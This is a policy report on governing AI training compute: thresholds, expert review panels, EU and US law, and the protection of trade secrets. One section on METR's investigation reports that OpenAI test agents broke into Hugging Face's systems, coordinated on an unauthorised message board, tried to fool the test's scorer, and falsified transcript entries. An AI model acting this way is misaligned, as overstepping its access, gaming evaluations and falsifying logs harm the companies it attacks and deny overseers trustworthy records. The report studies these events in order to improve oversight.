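A compute threshold can work even if compute is an inaccurate measure of danger, provided it is better than the other measures available at the same stage, which are weak. Nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. Small changes in a test's wording can alter its results, and a company can choose flattering tests. The number of users is unknown before release. "Effective compute", which adjusts the total for improvements in algorithms, should follow ability more closely, but researchers haven't agreed how to measure it, and the figure could reveal how far a company's methods have advanced. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but they use compute because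 no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do.

### Evidence that the link has weakened

A long-standing problem with fixed thresholds is that better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, a developer could match it with less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in a little over two years at the slow rate or less than seven months at the fast rate.

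A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as the largest training runs keep growing. More models pass it each year, including many that are no longer remarkable, and the models just below it become more capable.

A more capable model can also use less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. A threshold between the two would have triggered a review of GPT-4.5 but not of GPT-5.

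Later training stages help explain how this can happen. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is outdated now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But counting the later stages solves only part of the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developer A's reinforcement learning adds about 4% to its FLOP total, and it would add only that much even if it improved the model as much as a fivefold increase in compute.

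Compute used after training is even harder to include in a threshold. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's rules, the former US order and Britain's voluntary arrangements attach no duty to this compute. In Ansari's example, an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use much more compute on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of a particular model.

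Estimates of how much compute goes to inference differ widely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that inference uses four units of compute for every one spent on training. Kumar and Manning assume that training released models took 40% of AI compute in 2025, with inference, experiments and other uses taking the rest. They also mention an Epoch AI model that put training at 90% in 2024. A large share for inference may only mean that the company has many customers, so it isn't alarming in itself. The compute spent on each task matters more for a model's abilities.

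*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes combining the two kinds of compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b set how much training compute and inference compute count toward the score. If they were equal, a developer could cut training compute to a hundredth, use a hundred times more inference compute, and keep the same score. The score would deal with Ansari's example, but it's a poor trigger for early review. Developers know roughly how much training compute they will use, but customers may decide how long a finished model works on a problem, and a software update can raise the limit overnight. Barnett points out that this matters less if dangerous performance needs a great deal of inference, because it may then be possible only on large clusters that an authority already monitors.

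Distillation also undermines the assumption that less compute means a weaker model, because a model trained below the EU threshold can get much of its capability from a larger parent model.

Sara Hooker, whose criticism of compute thresholds Ansari reviews, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to the limited role they propose for thresholds. Later evidence supports Hooker where a law treats models below the threshold as safe. It is a weaker objection to using compute as a first filter, because authorities still have no other measure of a planned run that is as cheap and easy to check. Ansari takes a similar view and would keep thresholds for initial screening while adding rules for the use of finished models.

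### Using the trigger with other tests

False alarms do much less harm if crossing a threshold is treated as a reason to look and not as a finding of danger. Heim and Koessler compare this approach with American assessments of polluted sites, in which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a screening level and carry out a fuller study only if it does. Developer A would receive a notice that its run had passed 10^26 FLOP, along with a request for the file. If the answers were satisfactory, the panel could close the case without having called the model dangerous.

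A compute threshold doesn't catch a dangerous model that never reaches it, so other triggers are needed. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with ability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, using criteria that include its abilities, its training data and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The authority could notice a distilled model this way after release, or earlier if the model's record listed a very capable parent.

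Adding a threshold for each company's total compute is the natural way to cover experiments and discarded runs. Suppose the authority reviewed any run above 10^26 FLOP and any developer whose training and research together exceeded 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The company with 2,000 small experiments would be reviewed under the second threshold, even though none of its runs reached the first. The panel could then examine its research programme as a whole instead of reviewing each experiment separately.

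Every added trigger also brings false alarms. If three triggers each wrongly flagged 5% of companies, and their errors were unrelated, together they would wrongly flag about 14%.

### Which way to move the threshold

Nearly everyone who supports compute thresholds wants authorities to revise them, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a smaller run can then produce the same abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a treaty's threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering dangerous models. But a lower threshold covers more start-ups and universities, which Heim and Koessler see as a reason to raise the threshold. They would also raise it if reviewers learned that models of a given size were safe, or if society became better at coping with them.

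The AI Act requires the Commission to take "increased hardware efficiency" into account when it updates the threshold. Cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more dangerous, as Heim and Koessler point out, but they allow more companies to train one.

In Europe, much of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported for the trade publication MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of risk. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

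The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the whole law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that supports a pause on the largest runs, cites this as an example of how to keep a threshold current. This power has not yet led to a quick decision. An internal Commission note listed a threshold review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

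A fixed timetable for checking the threshold might help. Heim and Koessler want officials to check it at least every couple of months. An earlier treaty proposal, described by Scholefield and colleagues, would have governments meet at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

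Officials also need evidence for the new figure. The white paper recommends using ability tests to calibrate the threshold, although it describes them as too unreliable to be the main trigger. If tests showed that new models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP performed as well as the previous year's models trained with 10^26, the authority would have a reason to lower its threshold to about 3 × 10^25.

### How many cases reviewers would face

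Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will pass each threshold by 2028. They assume that total AI compute grows about fourfold a year, allocate 30–40% of it to training released models, and divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They also count the models within a factor of ten of the largest one to date, a threshold that rises as larger models appear.

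| Median forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, running total | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Above 10^28 FLOP, running total | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0–8 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, the real counts fell within their estimated ranges. That is encouraging, though they had only a few years of data for some assumptions. The estimates are also an imperfect guide to caseload because they leave out discarded runs and models that companies keep for internal use, and include models that a particular country's law might not cover.

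A fixed threshold would require a growing staff. The medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 and 48 above 10^25. Suppose each review takes three specialists six weeks, and each specialist works 45 weeks a year. The higher threshold would then require about 14 full-time reviewers in 2028 and the lower one about 19. The moving threshold would require six, with little change from year to year, although a year at the top of the forecast range would require 14.

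The moving threshold keeps the workload steady by dropping models that would once have qualified. If a few models pass 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, the threshold will have risen above 10^27, and a repeat of Developer A's run at 3.1 × 10^26 would no longer qualify. But even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, two years of progress would make the repeat as productive as a run of 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. Kumar and Manning say the choice of threshold depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the leaders. It's hard to see why a model that could help with a biological weapon would become safer because a rival had trained a larger one.

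A moving threshold also makes each developer's duties depend on its competitors. If Developer A's run were the largest so far, the threshold would be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival's run ten times larger would raise it to 3.1 × 10^26 and release almost all other developers from review. Developers would need to know the threshold before they started a run, so Kumar and Manning suggest fixing it for a period such as three months. The authority would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret.

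A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP could determine who files a report, since a short report takes little time to send or read. The moving threshold could then be used to select about 15 runs a year for automatic review. Reviewers could add smaller runs because of a mismatch, a capable parent model or a worrying test result.

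## Expert review of flagged training runs

To judge whether a flagged training run is dangerous, specialists need answers from the developer and usually a chance to test the model. Europe has given its officials strong powers to get both, though mainly for models already on the market. In the United States, outside reviewers have mostly worked by invitation.

### From flag to finding

The procedure in this part is an original sketch of how a light scheme could work, with some steps adapted from the CITES committees' reviews of wildlife exports.

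Suppose developer A starts its 90-day run on 1 May and reports 74 million chip-hours for the month. On 5 June, cloud company B reports that it billed A for 103 million. The authority flags the gap of 29 million and appoints three specialists.

Reviewers begin by checking the figures, because many flags will come from ordinary mistakes. One company may have billed for chips that the other reserved and never used, or the two may have closed their books on different days. If the corrected totals match, the case can end there.

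If they don't match, the panel asks in writing which jobs used the 29 million hours, who approved them and what model they produced. Developer A might answer that it used 20 million hours to serve customers and 9 million to train a second, smaller model. At 40% utilisation, 9 million H100-hours come to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That answer would account for all the hours, but it would also mean that A had trained an unreported model above the EU's threshold.

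The panel then collects evidence on what both models can do, how well the safeguards work and how A protects the weights. Next, it drafts a finding. The finding should separate facts the panel confirmed from those only the company asserted, and list anything the panel could not check. A reader who sees only "no concerns found" can't tell whether the panel tested the model or just read a presentation about it.

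Developer A needs a chance to reply before the finding becomes final. It may spot a factual error, or it may reject a recommendation and explain why. In a similar exchange, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's testing methods for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI released to the public. METR made recommendations, and OpenAI then published which ones it had applied and its reasons (METR, 2025). Publishing a reply takes the developer little effort and lets others see when its reasons are weak.

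| Stage | Days allowed | Day of the run when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | – | 36 |
| Check of the figures | 4 | 40 |
| Written answers | 7 | 47 |
| Tests and interviews | 14 | 61 |
| Draft finding | 7 | 68 |
| Developer's reply | 7 | 75 |
| Final finding | 3 | 78 |

A review on this timetable takes six weeks, less than a sixth of the minimum time for a full CITES review. Even so, Developer A would have used 87% of the run's compute by the time the panel finished.

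The mildest result is no action. If the records were poor but the models looked safe, the panel could ask for more reporting, such as weekly chip-hours until the run ends. It could also propose conditions, such as letting fewer employees handle the weights or having outsiders test the model before release. The most serious result is a recommendation to delay. In a scheme without licences, A could refuse the conditions or the delay unless another law required them.

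Delaying training is expensive. Stopping 100,000 chips for two weeks wastes 33.6 million chip-hours, or about $67 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. A company could use some of the chips for other work, but a panel would still want good evidence before recommending a halt. Delaying release costs the developer sales but leaves the cluster running, so the developer will often find that recommendation easier to accept. However, delaying release doesn't address theft of the weights or risks from the company's own use of the model.

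### What records can't answer

Most of a panel's questions need evidence beyond the compute records.

| Question | What compute records offer | What else reviewers need |
|---|---|---|
| Was the run bigger than reported? | A direct comparison of chip-hours and invoices | Usually nothing more |
| What was the missing compute for? | Job names, users and times, if the company logs them | Code samples and interviews with engineers |
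| Could the model help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon? | Only a rough expectation from its size | Tests by specialists in those fields |
| Do the safeguards work? | Nothing | Attempts to get round them |
| Could a thief copy the weights? | The site and the owner of the chips | Security documents, staff interviews and a trial break-in |
| Does the company plan to use the model internally? | Some sign, if it has reserved chips for inference | Interviews with managers |

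A panel that arrives during training can test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume after a crash. A poor score on a checkpoint isn't very reassuring, because the model may improve in the remaining weeks and again during reinforcement learning. A high score is more informative, because a model that can already find serious security flaws halfway through training probably still can when it is finished.

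Testers also need to know what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, since a thief or a dishonest employee could remove them. This requires more access than an ordinary customer gets. A company may have sound reasons to refuse unlimited access, but the finding should then state that the test covered the product, not the underlying model.

A written argument from the developer would give reviewers something to test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers planning the largest runs might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. This safety case would probably include the abilities and risks the developer expects, its security arrangements and its plans for testing. The forecast would be useful even if it turned out to be wrong. If a developer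 predicted that its model would solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks and a checkpoint solved 60%, the panel would have a specific reason to re-examine the safety case.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU comes closest to having an expert panel backed by law. Under the AI Act, the Commission appoints a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts for two-year terms. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for stricter regulation. An alert must describe the facts, give reasons and identify a contact at the developer. Compute records could support an alert on the second ground. If a compute provider's invoices suggested that a developer had used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model without notifying anyone, the panel could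 send an alert without knowing what the model could do.

The Commission can then decide whether to act. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and set a deadline for providing them. The panel cannot make such a demand itself but can ask the Commission to do so. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

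If documents aren't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, and can require access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. It can also use this power to investigate serious risks, particularly after an alert. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The developer has a right to be heard first, normally with at least ten working days to respond.

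These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By December, no qualified alert or compulsory model evaluation appears to have become public, so it is unknown how quickly the powers work in practice. The Act gives the Commission no deadline for responding to an alert.

The powers are also poorly suited to a run in progress. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 93 doesn't mention stopping a training run. The Commission could pursue Developer A for a late notification, but it probably couldn't tell A to stop on day 50.

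### State reports and the White House accord

California relies on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, places the most requirements on developers above the 10^26 threshold with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

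Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

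*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Ziosi 2026), describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. The verification part is less developed, because the law doesn't give the emergency office a right to test a model or interview its engineers, and Developer A could start and finish a 90-day run between two quarterly summaries. The reports would still be useful to a panel because a company would find it awkward to tell reviewers something that contradicted what it had told California.

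Illinois will add independent audits from 2028. Auditors who only compare a company's paperwork with its published policy could approve a weak policy that the company follows perfectly. They could find out much more by sampling job logs and repeating some of the safety tests.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a way to examine frontier models before public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. Defense One (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days to create a classified testing process for deciding which models it covers. If the tests are secret, outsiders can't check how officials choose the models.

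On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord calls for four layers at each company: internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the accord's text as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is narrower than assessing whether the controls are good enough, and none of the four layers mentions compute.

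The accord has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the audit results, PYMNTS notes. It also lets each company use its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two signatories could therefore both announce a clean audit after very different examinations, and the public would have no way to tell the audits apart.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December. According to the White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date, so the auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Because the accord now has dates,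 anyone can ask in January whether a company has named its auditor.

Some developers have promised to let outsiders stay longer. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator already knows the company's systems when something goes wrong and could question an engineer the same day. But the evaluator spends months among people whose work they are meant to criticise, and because the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it.

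Broad access has some precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was studying the risk from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) inside the companies that build them.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

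The best recent example of outsiders reviewing an AI company's records followed a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three people from AI safety groups to investigate: two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. A panel reviewing compute records would face similar problems to theirs, although none of their questions concerned compute.

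METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

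That last exclusion matters because METR had been asking for this kind of inquiry. The Decoder reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what caused the worst ones and how training had produced those causes, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding gaps in the data as they drafted. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what each agent did and reasoned. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators also received a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents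 had exchanged, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The extra data changed their understanding. Until the third visit, for example, they had mistaken an agent's name in the messages for the name of a project phase. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

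A compute panel could copy METR's check for missing records. The team picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had sent each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it could see only a little over 90% of the activity. A compute panel could pick 100 jobs at random from a cloud company's bills and look for each in the developer's log. METR's two sets of records both came from OpenAI, though, whereas the bills would come from a company other than the developer.

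More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in altering logs afterwards, but could not rule it out. Compute records could become similarly vulnerable if AI agents can write to the systems that log their own jobs. A second log that the agents can't access would help.

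The volume of material was also a problem, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. At one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65,000 hours to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found errors in this work, expects that others remain, and noticed that the model tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it.

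An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the rest, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers. METR could therefore read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same under different conditions. METR also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so it had to request each dataset and rely on the company to produce it.

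METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to say whether a removal had affected its conclusions. METR said that none had, apart from cases marked in the text. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and editing decisions. A public authority would face less of this pressure, because its investigations wouldn't depend on companies' goodwill.

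METR published its report on 26 August, 28 days after agreeing the scope and 44 days after the attack ended. OpenAI released its own report the same day. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not vouch for it, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) found that it still left some matters undisclosed. The outside inquiry produced facts that the public would otherwise have had to take from OpenAI. It was quick partly because the company cooperated and the hardest questions were out of scope.

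### Who can sit on a panel

A useful panel needs someone who understands large clusters, someone who can test models, and someone who knows computer security. Few people can do any of these jobs at the level of a frontier developer, and developers pay well for those who can.

The Carnegie study shows how quickly people change jobs. By the time it appeared in November 2026, one of its 13 writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California emergency office that receives the SB 53 reports, and one of its five advisers had joined OpenAI. The study discloses these moves, and none of them was improper. But a reviewer who hopes to work for Developer A soon has a reason to be lenient with it.

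The EU requires its panel members to be independent of AI developers and to declare their interests publicly. A compute authority could go further by paying members itself and barring them from working for a company for a year or two after reviewing it. It should also let a developer object to a reviewer with ties to a rival, but not choose the replacement.

Strict rules increase the number of specialists needed, and specialists are scarce. Fifteen cases a year with three reviewers each would create 45 places. If nobody served on more than two cases, the authority would need at least 23 specialists, and a larger pool to cover conflicts of interest. Academics could fill some places, as could former employees of developers once they had sold their shares. The chair needs experience of running an inquiry more than knowledge of AI, so a retired judge or an accident investigator might do the job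 well.

California has considered private reviewers as another source of expertise. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers SB 813, a state bill on independent verification organisations. These organisations could pay higher salaries than a government office. But if developers could choose among them, the organisations might compete by reviewing leniently, so the authority would do better to assign one to each case.

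### Before, during or after training

Plans are easiest to change if the review happens before training. If Developer A had given notice on 15 January, as it might have under the revoked American proposal, a six-week review would have ended on 26 February, leaving nine weeks to improve security or add tests before training. But the panel would have had no model to examine and would have depended on the developer's forecasts. Belfield suggests that such reviews could eventually become a requirement for approval, as with rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, and that change would turn a record-keeping scheme into a licensing scheme.

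A review during training can use real results, but an investigation that starts after an unexpected flag may finish too late to affect the run. Scheduled tests would avoid much of the delay. Developer A could agree in advance to test checkpoints after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the planned compute, around days 23, 45 and 68, and to send the scores to the panel within a few days. Training would continue unless a result passed a level that both sides had agreed was worrying. Because the developer would run the tests, the panel would need to repeat a few of them to check the scores.

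Reviewers have the most evidence once training is over, and Belfield proposes a check at this point, in which regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise a risky model's release. But companies can use a model internally long before they release it, if they release it at all. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal, so a review tied to public release would not have covered it. METR (2026) concludes from its pilot with the four developers that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing one model when it goes public, at least for the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes.

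A sensible arrangement would combine a short review of the plan, scheduled tests during the run and a full examination before the company uses the model widely. The full examination has to wait until training is complete, because a panel that tested Developer A's model between the main run and the reinforcement learning could miss abilities the model gained in the later stage.

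## Protecting commercial secrets in reports and reviews

Reviewers who read a developer's job logs and test its unfinished models learn things that would be valuable to its rivals. Even a one-line report can reveal a business plan when a reader combines it with public information. A records scheme therefore needs rules on who may see each item. The drawback is that people can't check figures they aren't allowed to see.

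### What each item gives away

The ranking below is original analysis and runs roughly from the least sensitive item to the most.

| Information | What a rival could learn | What a foreign state could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Little, since large data centres are hard to hide | Where to send spies or aim an attack |
| Chip totals | The largest run the developer could attempt | How the country's capacity compares with its own |
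| Run size | Roughly how capable the next model may be | Whether the country's developers are pulling ahead |
| Timing | When to expect a launch | When there will be weights worth stealing |
| Training data | Which suppliers and subjects the developer is paying for | Whether the developer is preparing a model for military or cyber work |
| Methods | How to get similar results from fewer chips | The same, which would weaken export controls on chips |
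| Model weights | Almost everything needed to run a copy | A finished model without the cost of training |

Training methods are probably among the secrets companies most want to protect. According to Maienza, in *Trade secrets in the AI era*, an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how the company trained it rather than in its source code. A government worried mainly about sabotage would give much more weight to protecting information about the site. A light record-keeping scheme doesn't need to collect model weights, and a review panel would need details of data and methods only in a flagged case.

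Some items reveal more when combined. The short filing suggested earlier for the 100,000-chip run was "One run, 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, 216 million chip-hours". Anyone who knows the H100's dense speed can calculate that those chip-hours could have produced at most 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so Developer A achieved 40% utilisation. A rival at 30% would learn that Developer A gets a third more work out of each chip.

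If the filing also gave the number of training tokens, the rival could use the weights-and-tokens formula to work out the number of active weights. It would then have a rough idea of what each answer costs A and how far A could cut its prices.

### From a FLOP figure to a launch date

Suppose the authority announces on 10 May that Developer A began a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 May. Cloud company B has already said in a press release that it installed 100,000 H100s for A. A rival calculates that the run will end on 29 July if utilisation is 40%. It doesn't know the true utilisation, so it also calculates end dates of 12 July for 50% and 29 August for 30%.

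The rival then looks at A's earlier models, which reached customers about ten weeks after the main run ended. This suggests that A will launch around 7 October, and almost certainly between 20 September and 7 November. The rival could release its own model in mid-September or offer A's largest customers a discount for signing a one-year contract in August.

The rival needed both figures to estimate the launch month, because the start date alone would have shown only that a large run had begun, and the FLOP total would not have shown when. If the authority had published both in January 2027, the rival would have learned nothing useful about an October launch.

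### Secrecy in European and American law

Article 78 of the EU AI Act binds the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to professional secrecy. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. The protection is for legitimate trade secrets, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes, but secrecy claims can also make the Act harder to enforce.

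An authority's duty to keep a company's secrets confidential does not entitle the company to withhold them from the authority. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) treats trade secrecy as a conditional limit on transparency, with a public authority mediating between the company and those who want the information. The paper draws on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 data-protection case about an Austrian consumer who failed an automated credit check and wanted to know why. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the other side may see. Under that model, Developer A could ask the AI Office to keep its job log from the public, but could not refuse to give the log to the Office.

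In its 2024 reporting proposal, the US Commerce Department promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act but had not yet settled how to protect the files. It called the information "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register notice and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

The promise comes from section 705 of the Act. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The prison term is the more serious deterrent, since $10,000 would rent Developer A's cluster for only three minutes at the earlier illustrative price of $2 a chip-hour.

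The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Federal agencies may still be able to share information that is withheld from the public. In an opinion on a separate law, the Export Administration Act, the Department of Justice concluded that the law barred disclosing confidential trade information to the public but not to other federal agencies. A court might read section 705 differently, but a developer should allow for the possibility that figures sent to Commerce will reach an intelligence agency.

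Congress may see companies' commercial secrets. The law protecting company documents held by the Federal Trade Commission bars their release to outsiders without the company's consent, but it does not bar their release to Congress. If Congress asks for material the company has marked confidential, the Commission must notify the company immediately. A law on AI training compute could require the same notice.

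California's SB 53 lets a large developer redact trade secrets or security details from its published safety framework. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Objections to compelled reporting

American companies could challenge compulsory reports on several legal grounds, and a short factual report would be easier to defend than a broad one. A company might first argue that the Defense Production Act was never meant for general oversight of AI. Section 705 allows the president to collect information needed to administer the Act, and since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of the defence industry. The section fits the survey Commerce described, but it is a weaker basis for permanent quarterly reports about every large run. Congress could remove this objection by passing a law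 specifically for compute.

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, also limits an agency's demands for documents. According to the Congressional Research Service, a demand must satisfy the law that authorises it, be for relevant documents that the government does not already have, and not abuse the court's process. A request for Developer A's chip-hours would probably meet these conditions, but a request for all its training code would be harder to justify unless the panel had a specific concern.

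Companies also need a chance to object. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not contest a demand before facing punishment. A scheme that sends written questions can easily give companies that chance.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could raise the same objection to a form that asks for its opinion of catastrophic risk. Courts generally give governments more room to require plain facts, such as the number of chip-hours used.

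In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets submitted to a regulator can count as property. If the government promises confidentiality and then publishes the data, it may owe the company compensation. A compute law could reduce this risk by stating at the outset which figures will become public, and when.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the checking, why companies should trust them, and how they would keep the information secure. They recall the 2016 dispute in which the FBI tried to make Apple help it open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Before a court heard the argument, the FBI found a private contractor to break into the phone, so the case never settled how far the government can compel a technology company to help. By contrast, the three authors note that leading AI companies had offered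 to cooperate and that Sam Altman had called in the Senate for an international body to verify compute. A company that supports verification in general can still sue over a particular form of it.

### What the Arms Trade Treaty lets countries leave out

CITES publishes most of its trade figures, but weapons treaties have had to allow more secrecy. The comparisons with compute in this part and the next are original analysis.

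Article 12 of *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) requires each country to record its arms export authorisations or its actual exports, and to keep the records for at least ten years. The treaty encourages countries to include the quantity, value, model and end user. Article 13 requires each country to report its authorised or actual imports and exports by 31 May of the following year, but allows it to leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information". This exemption appears only in Article 13, so a country that omits a sale from its report must still keep the record.

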